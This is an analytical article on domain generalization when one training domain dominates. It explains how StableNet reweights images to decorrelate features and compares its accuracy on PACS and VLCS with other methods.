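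$$P(\text{guitar})=\frac{233}{2857}\approx 8\%,\qquad P(\text{guitar}\mid\text{photo})=\frac{167}{538}\approx 31\%$$

In the unbalanced 5:1:1 version of PACS, these two probabilities are almost equal. Here a photograph is nearly four times as likely to show a guitar as a random training image.

A model that used only style would do best on the training images by labeling every photograph a guitar, every painting a person, and every cartoon or sketch an elephant. This rule is right for 1,064 training images, or 37%, compared with 20% for labeling every image an elephant. It is wrong for every test image, because the test photographs are elephants and houses, the test paintings are guitars and horses, and the test sketches are dogs, giraffes and people.

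By design, a class's target domain is never one of its source domains, so the classes shown in a given style during training never appear in that style at test time. For example, the model trains on 224 sketches, none of which shows a dog, and is then tested on 772 sketches of dogs. If it has learned to associate sketches with elephants, guitars, horses or houses, that association counts against the right answer for every sketch in the test.

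Style would mislead the model at any domain ratio, including 1:1:1, so a low score in this setting is weak evidence about dominance. Scores also depend heavily on a few classes, because Zhang and colleagues report accuracy over all test images together. Sketched dogs and giraffes make up 60% of the PACS test set.

The VLCS version has the same structure, but some of its groups are very small. Birds, for example, have 53 training images and 14 test images. The minor domains don't have enough images here either, so 205 of the dog images come from PASCAL, 29 from LabelMe and 21 from SUN, a ratio of about 10:1.4:1. Chairs make up 13% of the training images and 38% of the test images.

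Scores are even harder to compare across ratios in this setting. Zhang and colleagues assigned domains to classes in the same way at 5:1:1 and 3:1:1, but differently at 2:1:1. In VLCS at 5:1:1 and 3:1:1, about a third of the test images show people and come from Caltech, whose pictures centre on one object. At 2:1:1, the test images of people come from LabelMe instead. Ordinary pooled training scored 76% at 3:1:1 and 36% at 2:1:1, although the 2:1:1 version was meant to be more balanced. The drop is much more likely to come from the change of test images than from the change of ratio.

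Zhang and colleagues also applied the setting to NICO, which has 19 classes with ten contexts each, such as "on grass" or "running". They trained on eight contexts of each class and tested on the other two. NICO cannot be used for the unbalanced setting because its classes do not share the same contexts. They give the same 5:1:1 ratio for NICO, but three numbers are not enough to determine the sizes of eight source contexts, and their split tables cover only PACS and VLCS.

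### Digits that swap backgrounds

In the last of these designs, the background associated with one class in training belongs to another class in testing. PACS and VLCS have too few domains for this, so Zhang and colleagues made a new version of MNIST-M, a dataset of handwritten digits blended onto patches of photographs. They used 200 photographs and treated each one as a domain, because patches from the same photograph tend to look alike.

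The photographs were divided into ten groups, and each digit was given one group for its training backgrounds. One photograph in the group was the digit's dominant background. For testing, the whole group went to a different digit, and the same photograph remained dominant. For example, if most of the 3s in training are on a patch of forest, most of the 8s in testing might be too, and a model that relies on the forest will misclassify those 8s as 3s.

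In six versions, the dominant background supplies between 50% and 95% of a digit's training images. In a seventh, the backgrounds are random. The main text describes the range as 1:1 to 9.5:1, but 95% is 19:1, and 9.5:1 would be 90.5%. The percentages are probably correct, since the results use them as labels.

A higher percentage makes the shortcut easier to learn, but it does not make the background a better predictor of the digit. If no two digits share a group, each photograph appears with only one digit in training, so the background identifies the digit every time, even in the 50% version. If each group has 20 photographs and the remaining images are spread evenly among the other 19, the dominant photograph is 19 times as common as each of the others in its group in the 50% version and 361 times as common in the 95% version. In the 95% version, a network that recognized only ten backgrounds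 could classify 95% of its training images without using the digit.

This MNIST-M setup is a more severe test than a dominant domain in PACS because no training image shows a digit on another digit's background, so reweighting the training images cannot supply a counterexample. In the cow and camel example, grass appeared with both animals, and a large domain only changed how often it appeared with each.

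### Three designs with unequal classes

Later tests make the classes unequal on purpose. Cao and colleagues compared methods on three designs, called GINIDG, TotalHeavyTail and Duality, and described each with three measures. Let $n_k$ be the number of training images of class $k$, $N^d$ the number from domain $d$, and $n_k^d$ the number of images of class $k$ from domain $d$. The measures are

$$\frac{\max_k n_k}{\min_k n_k},\qquad \frac{\max_d N^d}{\min_d N^d},\qquad \frac{\max_k n_k^d}{\min_k n_k^d}$$

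The first measure compares the most common class with the rarest across all source domains, and the second compares the largest source domain with the smallest. For a 5:1:1 split, the second measure is 5. The last compares classes within a single domain, so every split has three values, one for each source domain.

GINIDG, the mildest of the three, follows the protocol of an earlier paper by Xia, Jing and Ding and is named after their method, a "generative inference network". In TotalHeavyTail, every domain has the same common classes and the same rare ones, and the common classes have far more examples. In Duality, a class that is common in one domain can be rare in another, and the domains also differ greatly in size. The table gives the range of each measure over the possible targets.

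| Design | Collection | Class ratio, all sources | Largest to smallest domain | Class ratio within a domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GINIDG | PACS | 12.4–16.5 | 1.8–3.4 | 3.7–48 |
| GINIDG | VLCS | 10.0–26.7 | 1.4–2.5 | 4.9–107 |
| TotalHeavyTail | PACS | 133–198 | 1.3–4.2 | 70–605 |
| TotalHeavyTail | VLCS | 131–144 | 1.2–2.0 | 64–704 |
| Duality | PACS (sketch target only) | 13.6 | 13.5 | 1–167 |
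| Duality | VLCS | 15.4–26.9 | 14.4–20.5 | 1–161 |

Only Duality has domains more unequal than a 5:1:1 split. On VLCS, the domain sizes in GINIDG are about as unequal as in the original collection, where the largest source domain is 1.3 to 2.4 times the size of the smallest. Results on GINIDG and TotalHeavyTail are mostly about unequal classes. Cao and colleagues describe the domains in TotalHeavyTail as relatively balanced. That description fits VLCS better than PACS, where the largest source domain is 4.2 times the size of the smallest when cartoons are the target.

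The ratios within domains can be high because the rarest class has only a few images. The ratios that appear to belong to LabelMe in TotalHeavyTail are 688, 229.33 and 172, which are 688 divided by 1, 3 and 4, so its rarest class probably had between one and four images. Where it had one, a second image would have halved the ratio.

Duality can have a ratio of 161 within a domain but only about 16 overall because the common classes differ between domains. A class with few images in one domain has more in another. This uneven pairing of classes and domains lets a model use style as a shortcut. Duality also has a dominant domain, so a low score does not show whether the uneven pairing or the dominant domain caused it.

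The PACS row for Duality covers only one target because the other published figures look wrong. For three of the four targets, every PACS figure is identical to a VLCS figure to two decimal places. For example, with paintings as the PACS target and Caltech as the VLCS target, both datasets have a class ratio of 26.92, a domain ratio of 20.51, and ratios within the domains of 137.60, 1.00 and 7.67. These matches are unlikely to be chance, because the two datasets contain different images and PACS has seven classes while VLCS has five.

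The duplicated figures most likely belong to VLCS. The figure 137.60 is in LabelMe's position in the VLCS row and is one fifth of 688, LabelMe's ratio in one of the TotalHeavyTail splits. The figure 161 appears in Caltech's position for all three targets where Caltech is a source, and is a third of Caltech's TotalHeavyTail ratio of 483. No figure in the PACS rows of TotalHeavyTail has such a simple relation to 137.60 or 161. But the sketch row has the same ratio for photographs (166.5) in both designs, as one would expect of real PACS counts. Cao and colleagues provide a script, idg_generate.py, that generates the splits. Its output is a better source for the PACS ratios than the printed table.

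The sampling method used by Cao and colleagues also weakens the effect of a dominant domain. At each training step they draw 32 images from every source domain, whatever its size, so each domain has the same weight in ordinary training. If the largest domain has 20 times as many images as the smallest, each image in the smallest appears about 20 times as often. The methods that Zhang and colleagues compared in the unbalanced setting don't use domain labels, so they cannot balance their batches this way. A 5:1:1 split in their tests probably gives the dominant domain five times the weight of each minor one, while a 20:1 split in Duality gives it no extra weight.

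## How does StableNet remove misleading correlations?

StableNet weights the training images to make the network's features as close to independent of one another as possible, then trains the network on the weighted images. Zhang and colleagues reason that a background such as water helps to predict "dog" only because it appears alongside dogs. If water is equally common with and without dogs in the weighted images, it no longer helps to predict the label.

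The training data has no labels showing which features describe the object and which describe the background. Zhang and colleagues therefore make all the features independent, which they call a conservative solution. This is known as feature decorrelation, and most of the objections to StableNet arise because it decorrelates every feature.

### A case with 100 images

Suppose a training set has 50 cows and 50 camels, and the network has one feature for the animal and one for the background.

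| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 45 | 5 |
| Camel | 5 | 45 |

The background agrees with the animal in 90 of the 100 images. The two features become independent, with equal total weight for each animal and each background, if every cell has a total weight of 25. Each image in the 45-image cells therefore gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56, and each image in the 5-image cells gets 25/5, or 5. The weights still add up to 100, but the background now agrees with the animal in only half of the weighted total.

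The price is that ten unusual images carry half the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted images that would carry as much information as the weighted set:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{90\times0.56^2+10\times5^2}\approx 36$$

Each of the ten exceptions has 5% of the total weight, so one wrong label among them does as much damage as five would in the unweighted set.

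The same calculation shows how weighting images can reduce a dominant domain's influence. In the earlier example with 7,000 cows and camels at 5:1:1, the background agrees with the class in 90% of domain A, 50% of B and 10% of C. If the network recognizes the animal perfectly, the weights are 0.69 where background and animal agree and 1.84 where they don't. Without using domain labels, this lowers domain A's share of the total weight from 71% to 57% and raises C's from 14% to 25%. The effective sample size is about 5,500. Weighting images also works when every domain shares the association, as with the black dogs in Wu's example, because a white dog can get more weight than a black dog in the same domain.

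However, reweighting cannot supply combinations of digit and background that are missing from the training data, as some are in the swapped-background version of MNIST-M. StableNet still beat an ordinary network there, so giving more weight to exceptions does not fully explain how it works. One possible explanation is that different photographs share textures and colours, so reweighting can still weaken the correlation between these features and the digits.

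### Measuring dependence between features

Real features are continuous numbers, so there are no cells to equalize. Ordinary correlation is not enough either, because it only detects straight-line relationships. For example, feature $A$ might record the direction a horse faces, with −1 for left, 0 for towards the viewer and 1 for right, while $B$ is 1 if the horse is in profile and 0 otherwise. $A$ determines $B$, since $B=A^2$, but their correlation is zero if the three directions are equally common.

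StableNet detects such relationships by first passing each feature through several random waves, called random Fourier features:

$$u(x)=\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x+\phi)$$

The program draws $\omega$ from a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. A wave can turn a curved relationship into a linear one. For example, $\cos(\pi A)$ is −1 for a horse facing left or right and 1 for a horse facing the viewer, so it is perfectly correlated with $B$. Two variables are independent if, within a rich enough family of functions, no function of one is correlated with any function of the other. A few random waves approximate that family, and Zhang and colleagues regard five per feature as enough.

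For features $A$ and $B$, with five waves each in the vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, StableNet calculates a 5 × 5 matrix, the weighted cross-covariance:

$$\hat\Sigma_{AB;w}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(w_i\mathbf{u}(A_i)-\frac1n\sum_j w_j\mathbf{u}(A_j)\Big)^{T}\Big(w_i\mathbf{v}(B_i)-\frac1n\sum_j w_j\mathbf{v}(B_j)\Big)$$

Squaring the 25 entries and adding them up gives the squared Frobenius norm, a single number that is near zero when the waves are uncorrelated. StableNet looks for the weights that minimize the total over all pairs of features:

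$$w^*=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{i<j}\big\|\hat\Sigma_{Z_iZ_j;w}\big\|_F^2,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=n$$

Here $Z_i$ is the network's $i$-th feature. Without the condition that the weights sum to $n$, setting them all to zero would give a perfect score.

In the printed formula, each image's weight appears in both brackets, so the product contains $w_i^2$. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea of weighting to *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), whose formula contains $w_i$ only once. For the 100 images, with each feature coded as +1 or −1 and the waves left out, the formula with one $w_i$ is zero at the balancing weights of 0.56 and 5. The formula with $w_i^2$ is zero at 0.83 and 2.5, where the background still agrees with the animal in 75% of the weighted total. The extra factor may be a notation error, but if the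 program follows the printed formula, it weakens correlations without fully removing them.

Zhang and colleagues considered other measures of dependence. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a standard test, takes more computation as batches grow, and mutual information needs approximations that are hard to combine with ordinary image networks. They also distinguish StableNet, which changes only how much each image counts in training, from disentanglement, which forces the features themselves to become independent and so changes what they represent. None of the disentanglement models they trained, all based on variational autoencoders, did better than an ordinary ResNet-18.

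### How the training works

The weights depend on the features, and the features change as the network trains, so StableNet alternates between the two. All the weights start at 1. Calculating dependence over the whole training set at every step would take too much memory and time, so the program works on one batch of images at a time and keeps a small summary of earlier batches:

1. Pass a batch of $B$ images through the network to get their features.
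2. Add $k$ saved groups of features and weights, each the size of a batch, for a total of $(k+1)B$ rows.
3. Adjust the weights of the current batch over several rounds to reduce dependence across all the rows. The saved weights stay fixed.
4. Update the network using the batch's classification loss, with each image's loss multiplied by its weight.
5. Blend the batch's features and weights into the saved groups, then move on to the next batch.

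At test time the network classifies images as usual, with no weights.

The blending in step 5 follows the rule

$$Z'_{G}=\alpha Z_{G}+(1-\alpha)Z_{L}$$

where $Z_G$ is a saved group and $Z_L$ is the current batch. The weights follow the same rule. Each group has its own $\alpha$, so a group with a large value changes slowly and one with a small value mostly reflects recent batches.

The saved groups are a rough substitute for the dataset. Each saved row is a running average of the features of images that occupied that position in earlier batches, perhaps a cow on grass, then a camel on sand. With $\alpha=0.9$, the variance of the saved features would be only about 5% of the variance for single images. Averaging preserves the linear correlation between two features but blurs non-linear dependence, which the random waves are meant to detect. The horse's direction and profile, for example, would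 look almost independent after averaging. Most of the information about non-linear dependence must therefore come from the current batch and from the groups that change quickly.

The program also learns a new weight for an image each time the image appears. A batch may contain no exceptions of a given kind. If 5% of the images are camels on grass, about one in five batches of 32 will have none.

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty with a strength of 0.3 to the search for weights and use a learning rate of 3.0 for the weights. According to the code repository, *StableNet*, such settings can affect accuracy, their best values vary with the task and even the random seed, and users need to tune them carefully. The source images available for tuning contain the same misleading associations as the training data, so the settings that score best on them may leave those associations in place.

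### Ablations and saliency maps

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing or resizing them one at a time on NICO, the collection of photographs with ten contexts per class. Without the random Fourier features, StableNet can reduce only linear correlation, and it performed worse. They concluded that non-linear dependence is common among visual features and keeps networks from learning the true link between image and class. They also varied the number of Fourier features, from a fraction of the number of original features to ten times as many. Using more of them measures dependence more accurately but takes more computation.

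The saved groups mainly made results more consistent. Without them, the program learned weights from each batch alone, and accuracy varied noticeably. As the saved groups grew, accuracy rose slightly and its variance fell sharply. This fits the problem that some batches lack exceptions to the misleading correlations.

These experiments provide limited evidence about unequal domains. The networks for NICO started from random parameters, whereas those for PACS and VLCS had already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, so dependence among features may differ between the two groups. The experiments also lacked a control for the effect of uneven weights alone. A simple control would shuffle the learned weights among the images in each batch, which keeps the effective sample size the same but destroys the decorrelation. If accuracy stayed high, independence could not be the reason for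 it. Zhang and colleagues did not report the effective sample size or how much dependence remained after weighting, either of which would show more directly whether the mechanism works as intended.

The StableNet paper includes saliency maps, which show how strongly the score for a class responds to a small change in each pixel. The ordinary network's maps highlight the water as well as the dogs, while StableNet's maps are bright on the object and mostly dark around it. The maps seem to reflect how a network was trained. Those for JiGen, which trains a network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from its images, have bright lines where the edges of the puzzle pieces would be.

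A dark background in a saliency map does not prove that the network ignores the background. The map measures sensitivity to tiny changes, while moving a dog from water to grass changes thousands of pixels. Replacing the backgrounds and counting how many predictions change would be a better test. The maps also cannot reveal a misleading feature within the object, such as a dog's colour or the direction a horse faces. This matters for PACS, where many sketches have little or no background.

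### The linear theory behind it

StableNet grew out of a line of research called stable learning, which began with linear models. Kuang and colleagues divide the input variables into stable ones, $S$, whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere, and unstable ones, $V$, which have no effect on the outcome but may be correlated with it. They assume that the outcome depends on $S$ partly through a curve, $g(S)$, that the linear model leaves out:

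$$Y=S\beta_S+g(S)+\varepsilon$$

Ordinary regression gives an unstable variable a non-zero coefficient if the variable happens to be correlated with the curvature the model leaves out. Suppose crop yields rise with temperature and then level off, which a straight line cannot follow. If farms in the hottest places tend to have red barns, the model will use barn colour to correct its predictions there, and it will be wrong in a region where barn colours follow a different pattern. Making temperature and barn colour independent prevents this because barn colour then no longer helps correct the predictions.

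The method of Kuang and colleagues, decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), alternates between learning weights and fitting the model, as StableNet does. It removes only linear correlation, and it penalizes large squared weights. They prove that suitable weights exist as the number of examples grows without limit, if the number of variables stays fixed. One solution is

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_p)}{p(x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_p)}$$

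The numerator is how common a combination of values would be if the variables were independent, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. For a cow on grass this gives (0.5 × 0.5)/0.45, or 0.56, as before.

Another method, SRDO, estimates this ratio directly. In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) build an artificial dataset by drawing each variable separately at random from the real data, which breaks all links between variables. They then train a classifier to tell artificial examples from real ones. A real example that looks artificial has an unusual combination of values, so it gets a large weight.

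Shen and colleagues also work out when weighting helps. Let $\delta$ be the largest error from the part of the outcome that the linear model misses, $\sigma$ the size of the random noise, and $\tilde\gamma^2$ the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' weighted covariance matrix, which is close to zero when some variables nearly duplicate others. The error in the coefficients is then of the order of

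$$\frac{\delta}{\tilde\gamma}+\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\overline{w^2}}{n}}$$

where $\overline{w^2}$ is the average squared weight. Since the weights average 1, $n/\overline{w^2}$ is the effective sample size. Decorrelation raises $\tilde\gamma$ and so reduces the first term, which no amount of data would reduce. Uneven weights make the square root in the second term larger, and this matters most when data is scarce.

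Their simulations show the trade-off. They trained on ten variables in five pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, and tested on data with different correlations. With 500 training examples, SRDO and ordinary least squares had nearly the same average prediction error (1.385 and 1.382), but SRDO's coefficients were less accurate. SRDO had the lower error with 2,000 examples (1.384 compared with 1.613) and with 10,000 (1.269 compared with 1.574).

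Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the strongest guarantee in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*. With unlimited data and weights that make all the variables independent, a weighted linear regression gives a coefficient of exactly zero to every variable outside the smallest set sufficient for predicting the outcome. This holds even if the true relationship is non-linear. With limited data, part of the error shrinks as the number of examples grows, and part depends on how far the weights are from the ideal. In simulations with 10,000 examples, DWR and SRDO picked out the five stable variables among ten better than standard selection methods did. DWR failed when the outcome was a complicated function and the spurious correlation was strong, but SRDO, which also reduces non-linear dependence, did much better. This supports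 StableNet's use of random waves.

The guarantee does not directly apply to StableNet. Xu and colleagues note that their definitions may not apply to problems with more than two classes, and PACS has seven. The guarantee also requires mutual independence, while StableNet only reduces dependence between pairs of variables. Three variables can be independent in pairs but not all together. For example, whether two fair coin flips match is independent of each flip alone, but not of both flips together.

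More basically, the background must add no information about the class once the object's features are known. The 100-image case meets this condition because the animal feature is always right. In the earlier example, where shape is right 80% of the time, the background still helps predict the class when shape is known. At 5:1:1, weights that make shape and background independent reduce the background's agreement with the class only from 73% to 66%, and also reduce shape's agreement from 80% to 76%. Weights based on the features alone cannot change how likely each class is for a given combination of shape and background, so the best possible classifier stays the same. Decorrelation therefore best suits cases where the object is easy to recognize but the network uses the background anyway.

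It is less obvious why weights should help a deep network even then. The theory concerns models that are too simple for the data. Without this mismatch, an ordinary model could learn the stable variables by itself, as Yu, Cui and colleagues point out (*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, 2022). Deep networks are flexible enough to fit almost any training set, so the explanation probably lies in how they train. Weights can remove statistical skew, one of the two effects that Nagarajan and colleagues identified, because background and class have no weighted association when their weighted agreement is 50%. The other effect, geometric skew, remains because the boundary with the widest gap between classes depends on which images are in the training set, not on their weights. On this reasoning, StableNet's advantage should shrink if training continues for long enough. Zhang and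 colleagues trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on PACS and VLCS and did not vary this number.

### What independence costs

Making every feature independent also removes useful correlations. A mane and long legs appear together because horses have both. To make them independent, a program has to give large weights to the few images where only one is visible, such as a photo of a horse with its legs hidden in tall grass. This reduces the effective amount of training data without removing anything misleading.

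The effective sample size shrinks further with each additional pair of correlated features. In the 100-image case, one pair reduced it to 36% of the original. With five such pairs, each independent of the others, exact weights would reduce it to 0.36⁵, or 0.6%.

In practice StableNet cannot come close to full independence. ResNet-18 describes each image with 512 features, which form 130,816 pairs, and with five waves per feature the weights would have to reduce about 3.3 million numbers to zero. The 5:1:1 version of PACS with sketches as the target has only 2,858 training images to weight. Some combinations of features are also missing. In the PACS sketches, lack of colour and thin black lines go together, and there are no brightly coloured sketches to separate them. This violates Xu and colleagues' assumption that every combination of feature values can occur. One advantage of incomplete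 independence is that the weights stay more even than weights that achieved full independence would be.

Yu and colleagues measured how much this can hurt predictions in a linear setting. They made the stable variables strongly correlated with one another (0.9), then trained each method in one environment and tested it in several others. The table gives the average prediction error. SVI is their own method, sparse variable independence.

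| Training examples | Least squares | DWR | SRDO | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.435 | 0.586 | 0.601 | 0.356 |
| 1,500 | 0.411 | 0.565 | 0.611 | 0.369 |
| 2,000 | 0.428 | 0.421 | 0.433 | 0.357 |

With 1,500 examples or fewer, decorrelating all the variables was clearly worse than not decorrelating at all. At small sample sizes, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual one. DWR's errors varied less between environments, with a standard deviation of 0.043 against 0.084 for least squares at 1,000 examples, but its error in its worst environment was still higher. The simulation suits SVI, which addresses strong correlation among useful variables. Even so, these models needed about 2,000 examples to match least squares, though they had very few variables compared with an image network.

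SVI estimates the probability $\mu_i$ that each variable is stable and multiplies the covariance of variables $i$ and $j$ by

$$A_{ij}=1-\mu_i\mu_j$$

If both variables are probably stable, the factor is close to zero and the method does not try to remove their correlation. The method alternates between choosing variables and learning weights, so that each step can improve the other. The weights can be imperfect because the model requires only that the correlation between stable and unstable variables be weak. Yu and colleagues prove that when this correlation is weak, a regression that penalizes the number or size of its coefficients selects the right variables with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

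Like StableNet, *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) combines random Fourier features with learned weights. It warns that in deep networks these features may scatter class-separating information across many dimensions, so its method balances decorrelation against preserving that information.

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) proposes a different remedy, which keeps the goal of full independence but averages several sets of weights to make them less erratic. According to the paper, an iterative remedy like SVI needs the outcome to learn the weights, and it is slow because each round has to wait for the one before. In the averaging approach, the separate sets of weights can be learned at the same time.

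In the 100-image case, averaging the weights over several runs can remove the variation between runs, but not the unevenness needed to make animal and background independent. Suppose one run gives the five cows on sand weights of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and does the same for the five camels on grass. Each combination of animal and background still has a total weight of 25, so animal and background are independent, but the effective sample size is 28 instead of 36. If other runs give the large weights to different images, the average weight of each of these ten images moves towards 5, and the effective sample size moves towards 36. It cannot go higher with these totals, because the ten images must still have half the total weight.

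Averaging sets of weights can also bring a correlation back. Giving every cow a weight of 2 and every camel 0 makes the animal feature constant, and a constant is independent of everything. Giving every camel 2 and every cow 0 has the same effect. The average of these two sets is a weight of 1 for every image, which restores the original 90% agreement. To prevent this, all the sets must give the features the same weighted averages, a condition that Xu and colleagues include in their definition of valid weights. StableNet has no such condition, and its search for weights does not explicitly preserve the proportions of the classes.

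## Which methods hold up when one domain dominates?

Zhang and colleagues compared StableNet with pooled training and five other methods that need no domain labels. StableNet had the highest average accuracy on PACS and VLCS at every unequal ratio. At 5:1:1, it was about 6.5 points ahead of pooled training on both. Most of this advantage does not depend on a dominant domain, because StableNet was also about 5 points ahead in the ordinary test, which uses all the source images.

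### How the rival methods work

On PACS and VLCS, every method started from the same network, a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet.

*Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (Carlucci, D'Innocente et al., 2019) introduced JiGen, which cuts each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and rearranges the pieces in one of 30 set patterns. The network learns to name the object in the intact image and to identify the pattern in the shuffled one, which should teach it how an object's parts fit together in any style.

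*Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) presents M-ADA, a method designed for training on a single source domain. M-ADA makes altered copies of the training images that are harder to classify. It pushes the copies away from ordinary training images in their pixels but keeps them close to the originals in the network's features, so that the labels still apply.

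DG-MMLD clusters the training images by style and uses the clusters in place of the missing domain labels. A second network learns to predict an image's cluster from its features, while the main network learns features that make this prediction difficult. Matsuura and Harada (2019), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, measured style by the mean and standard deviation of the features in the main network's early layers.

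Representation self-challenging (RSC) finds the features that contribute most to the correct prediction, sets the top third to zero and makes the network predict from the rest. A network that relied on one strong cue then has to learn others. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied this to a third of the images in each batch.

Focal loss reduces the weight of images that the network already classifies confidently. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

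$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Focal loss reduces the weight of images the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. With $\gamma=2$, an image at 90% confidence in the correct class keeps 1% of its usual loss, and an image at 50% keeps 25%. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) proposed it for object detectors, where easy background regions vastly outnumber objects. In principle, it could also limit a dominant domain's influence once that domain's images become easy to classify.

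### Accuracy at each ratio

The tables give average accuracy over the four targets, in percent. Zhang and colleagues tested focal loss only at 3:1:1.

PACS:

| Method | Ordinary test | 2:1:1 | 3:1:1 | 5:1:1 | Change, ordinary to 5:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 79.90 | 75.52 | 78.07 | 72.93 | −7.0 |
| JiGen | 80.51 | 76.96 | 77.17 | 74.53 | −6.0 |
| M-ADA | 73.16 | 71.11 | 69.39 | 68.00 | −5.2 |
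| DG-MMLD | 81.83 | 78.26 | 80.61 | 72.59 | −9.2 |
| RSC | 85.15 | 78.34 | 81.20 | 76.06 | −9.1 |
| Focal loss | – | – | 76.09 | – | – |
| StableNet | 84.69 | 80.42 | 82.44 | 79.66 | −5.0 |

VLCS:

| Method | Ordinary test | 2:1:1 | 3:1:1 | 5:1:1 | Change, ordinary to 5:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.48 | 66.84 | 65.24 | 61.54 | −10.9 |
| JiGen | 75.14 | 68.89 | 65.94 | 64.54 | −10.6 |
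| M-ADA | 50.46 | 64.29 | 52.62 | 53.37 | +2.9 |
| DG-MMLD | 76.18 | 68.26 | 63.46 | 61.89 | −14.3 |
| RSC | 76.16 | 68.17 | 65.82 | 64.33 | −11.8 |
| Focal loss | – | – | 59.92 | – | – |
| StableNet | 77.65 | 70.61 | 68.64 | 67.99 | −9.7 |

At all three unequal ratios, RSC came second on PACS and JiGen came second on VLCS. Focal loss did worse than pooled training, by 2.0 points on PACS and 5.3 on VLCS.

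StableNet ranked first on all eight individual targets at 5:1:1, on six at 3:1:1 and on seven at 2:1:1. The two exceptions at 3:1:1 were art paintings, where it was third, 5.3 points behind RSC, and PASCAL, where it scored 63.65%, behind RSC (65.32%), DG-MMLD (64.96%) and JiGen (64.42%). The PASCAL result, from Zhang and colleagues' own table, contradicts their statement that StableNet beat the other methods on every VLCS target at that ratio.

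The largest change in the ranking is between StableNet and RSC. On PACS, RSC leads by 0.5 points in the ordinary test and trails by 3.6 at 5:1:1. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues took the other methods' ordinary PACS scores from the original papers and ran the unequal tests themselves. On VLCS, they ran both methods in both tests, and StableNet's lead over RSC grew from 1.5 points to 3.7, about half the shift on PACS.

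Zhang and colleagues argue that StableNet beats pooled training in the ordinary test because it removes misleading correlations, which persist even when the source domains are similar in size. Weighting images unevenly might also help for some reason unrelated to those correlations.

### Less data and less balance

The 5:1:1 version has far fewer images than the ordinary test as well as a dominant domain, so a fall in accuracy between the two can't be attributed to the dominant domain alone. For each target, the table gives the share of source images that remain at 5:1:1 and the change in accuracy from the ordinary test in percentage points.

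| Target | Dominant domain | Source images kept | Pooled training | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Sketch | 66% | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Sketch | Art painting | 47% | −10.3 | −10.4 |
| Art painting | Cartoon | 41% | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Cartoon | Photo | 30% | −6.3 | −5.8 |
| PASCAL | SUN | 59% | −9.2 | −7.8 |
| LabelMe | PASCAL | 57% | −1.6 | −2.8 |
| Caltech | LabelMe | 40% | −11.8 | −8.4 |
| SUN | Caltech | 27% | −21.2 | −19.6 |

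On VLCS, accuracy fell most on the two targets that lost the largest share of their training images (SUN and Caltech). The pattern is weaker on PACS, where the cartoon target lost the most images but had only the third-largest fall.

SUN shows that the ratio can mislead. In the ordinary test, its sources are 2,363 images from PASCAL, 1,859 from LabelMe and 991 from Caltech. In the 2:1:1 version, they are 991 from Caltech, 494 from PASCAL and 467 from LabelMe. The accuracy of pooled training falls from 68.8% in the ordinary version to 52.6% in the 2:1:1 version. Unequal sizes alone cannot explain this, because the largest source is 2.4 times the size of the smallest in the ordinary version and only 2.1 times in the other. Accuracy could have fallen because there were 63% fewer training images, or because Caltech, whose pictures show single objects, went from 19% of those images to 51%.

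The change from 3:1:1 to 5:1:1 is a better test because the test sets are the same size and the total number of images falls by only 10% to 16% on the seven targets with legible counts for both ratios. Pooled training lost 5.1 points on PACS and 3.7 on VLCS, while StableNet lost 2.8 and 0.7. This supports the claim that StableNet holds up better as one domain becomes more dominant.

But accuracy can also fall by similar amounts when the training domains are closer to equal. Pooled training on PACS scored 78.1% at 3:1:1 but 75.5% at 2:1:1, even though the 2:1:1 version has more images. It did worse on all four targets at 2:1:1. On sketches, it scored 64.6% at 2:1:1, below the 65.8% it scored at 5:1:1 with 1,230 fewer training images. Of the other methods tested at both 2:1:1 and 3:1:1, all except M-ADA also had a lower PACS average at 2:1:1.

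Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to shift the accuracy of so many methods in the same direction. A shared cause is more plausible, such as an unlucky draw of images for the minor domains or the poorer match in class proportions across domains at 2:1:1. Whatever the cause, it can change accuracy by several points, so comparing one method across ratios is less reliable than comparing several methods on the same split.

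On PACS, StableNet fell less from the ordinary test than pooled training did, mostly because of one target, paintings. With cartoons dominant, pooled training lost 8.2 points on paintings and StableNet lost 1.6. On each of the other three targets, the two falls were within a point of each other. When the ratio went from 3:1:1 to 5:1:1, pooled training fell by 7.5 points on paintings, RSC by 8.7 and DG-MMLD by 17.7, while StableNet rose by 1.0. Zhang and colleagues tried only one dominant domain for each target, so nobody knows whether StableNet would do as well on paintings if photographs or sketches were dominant.

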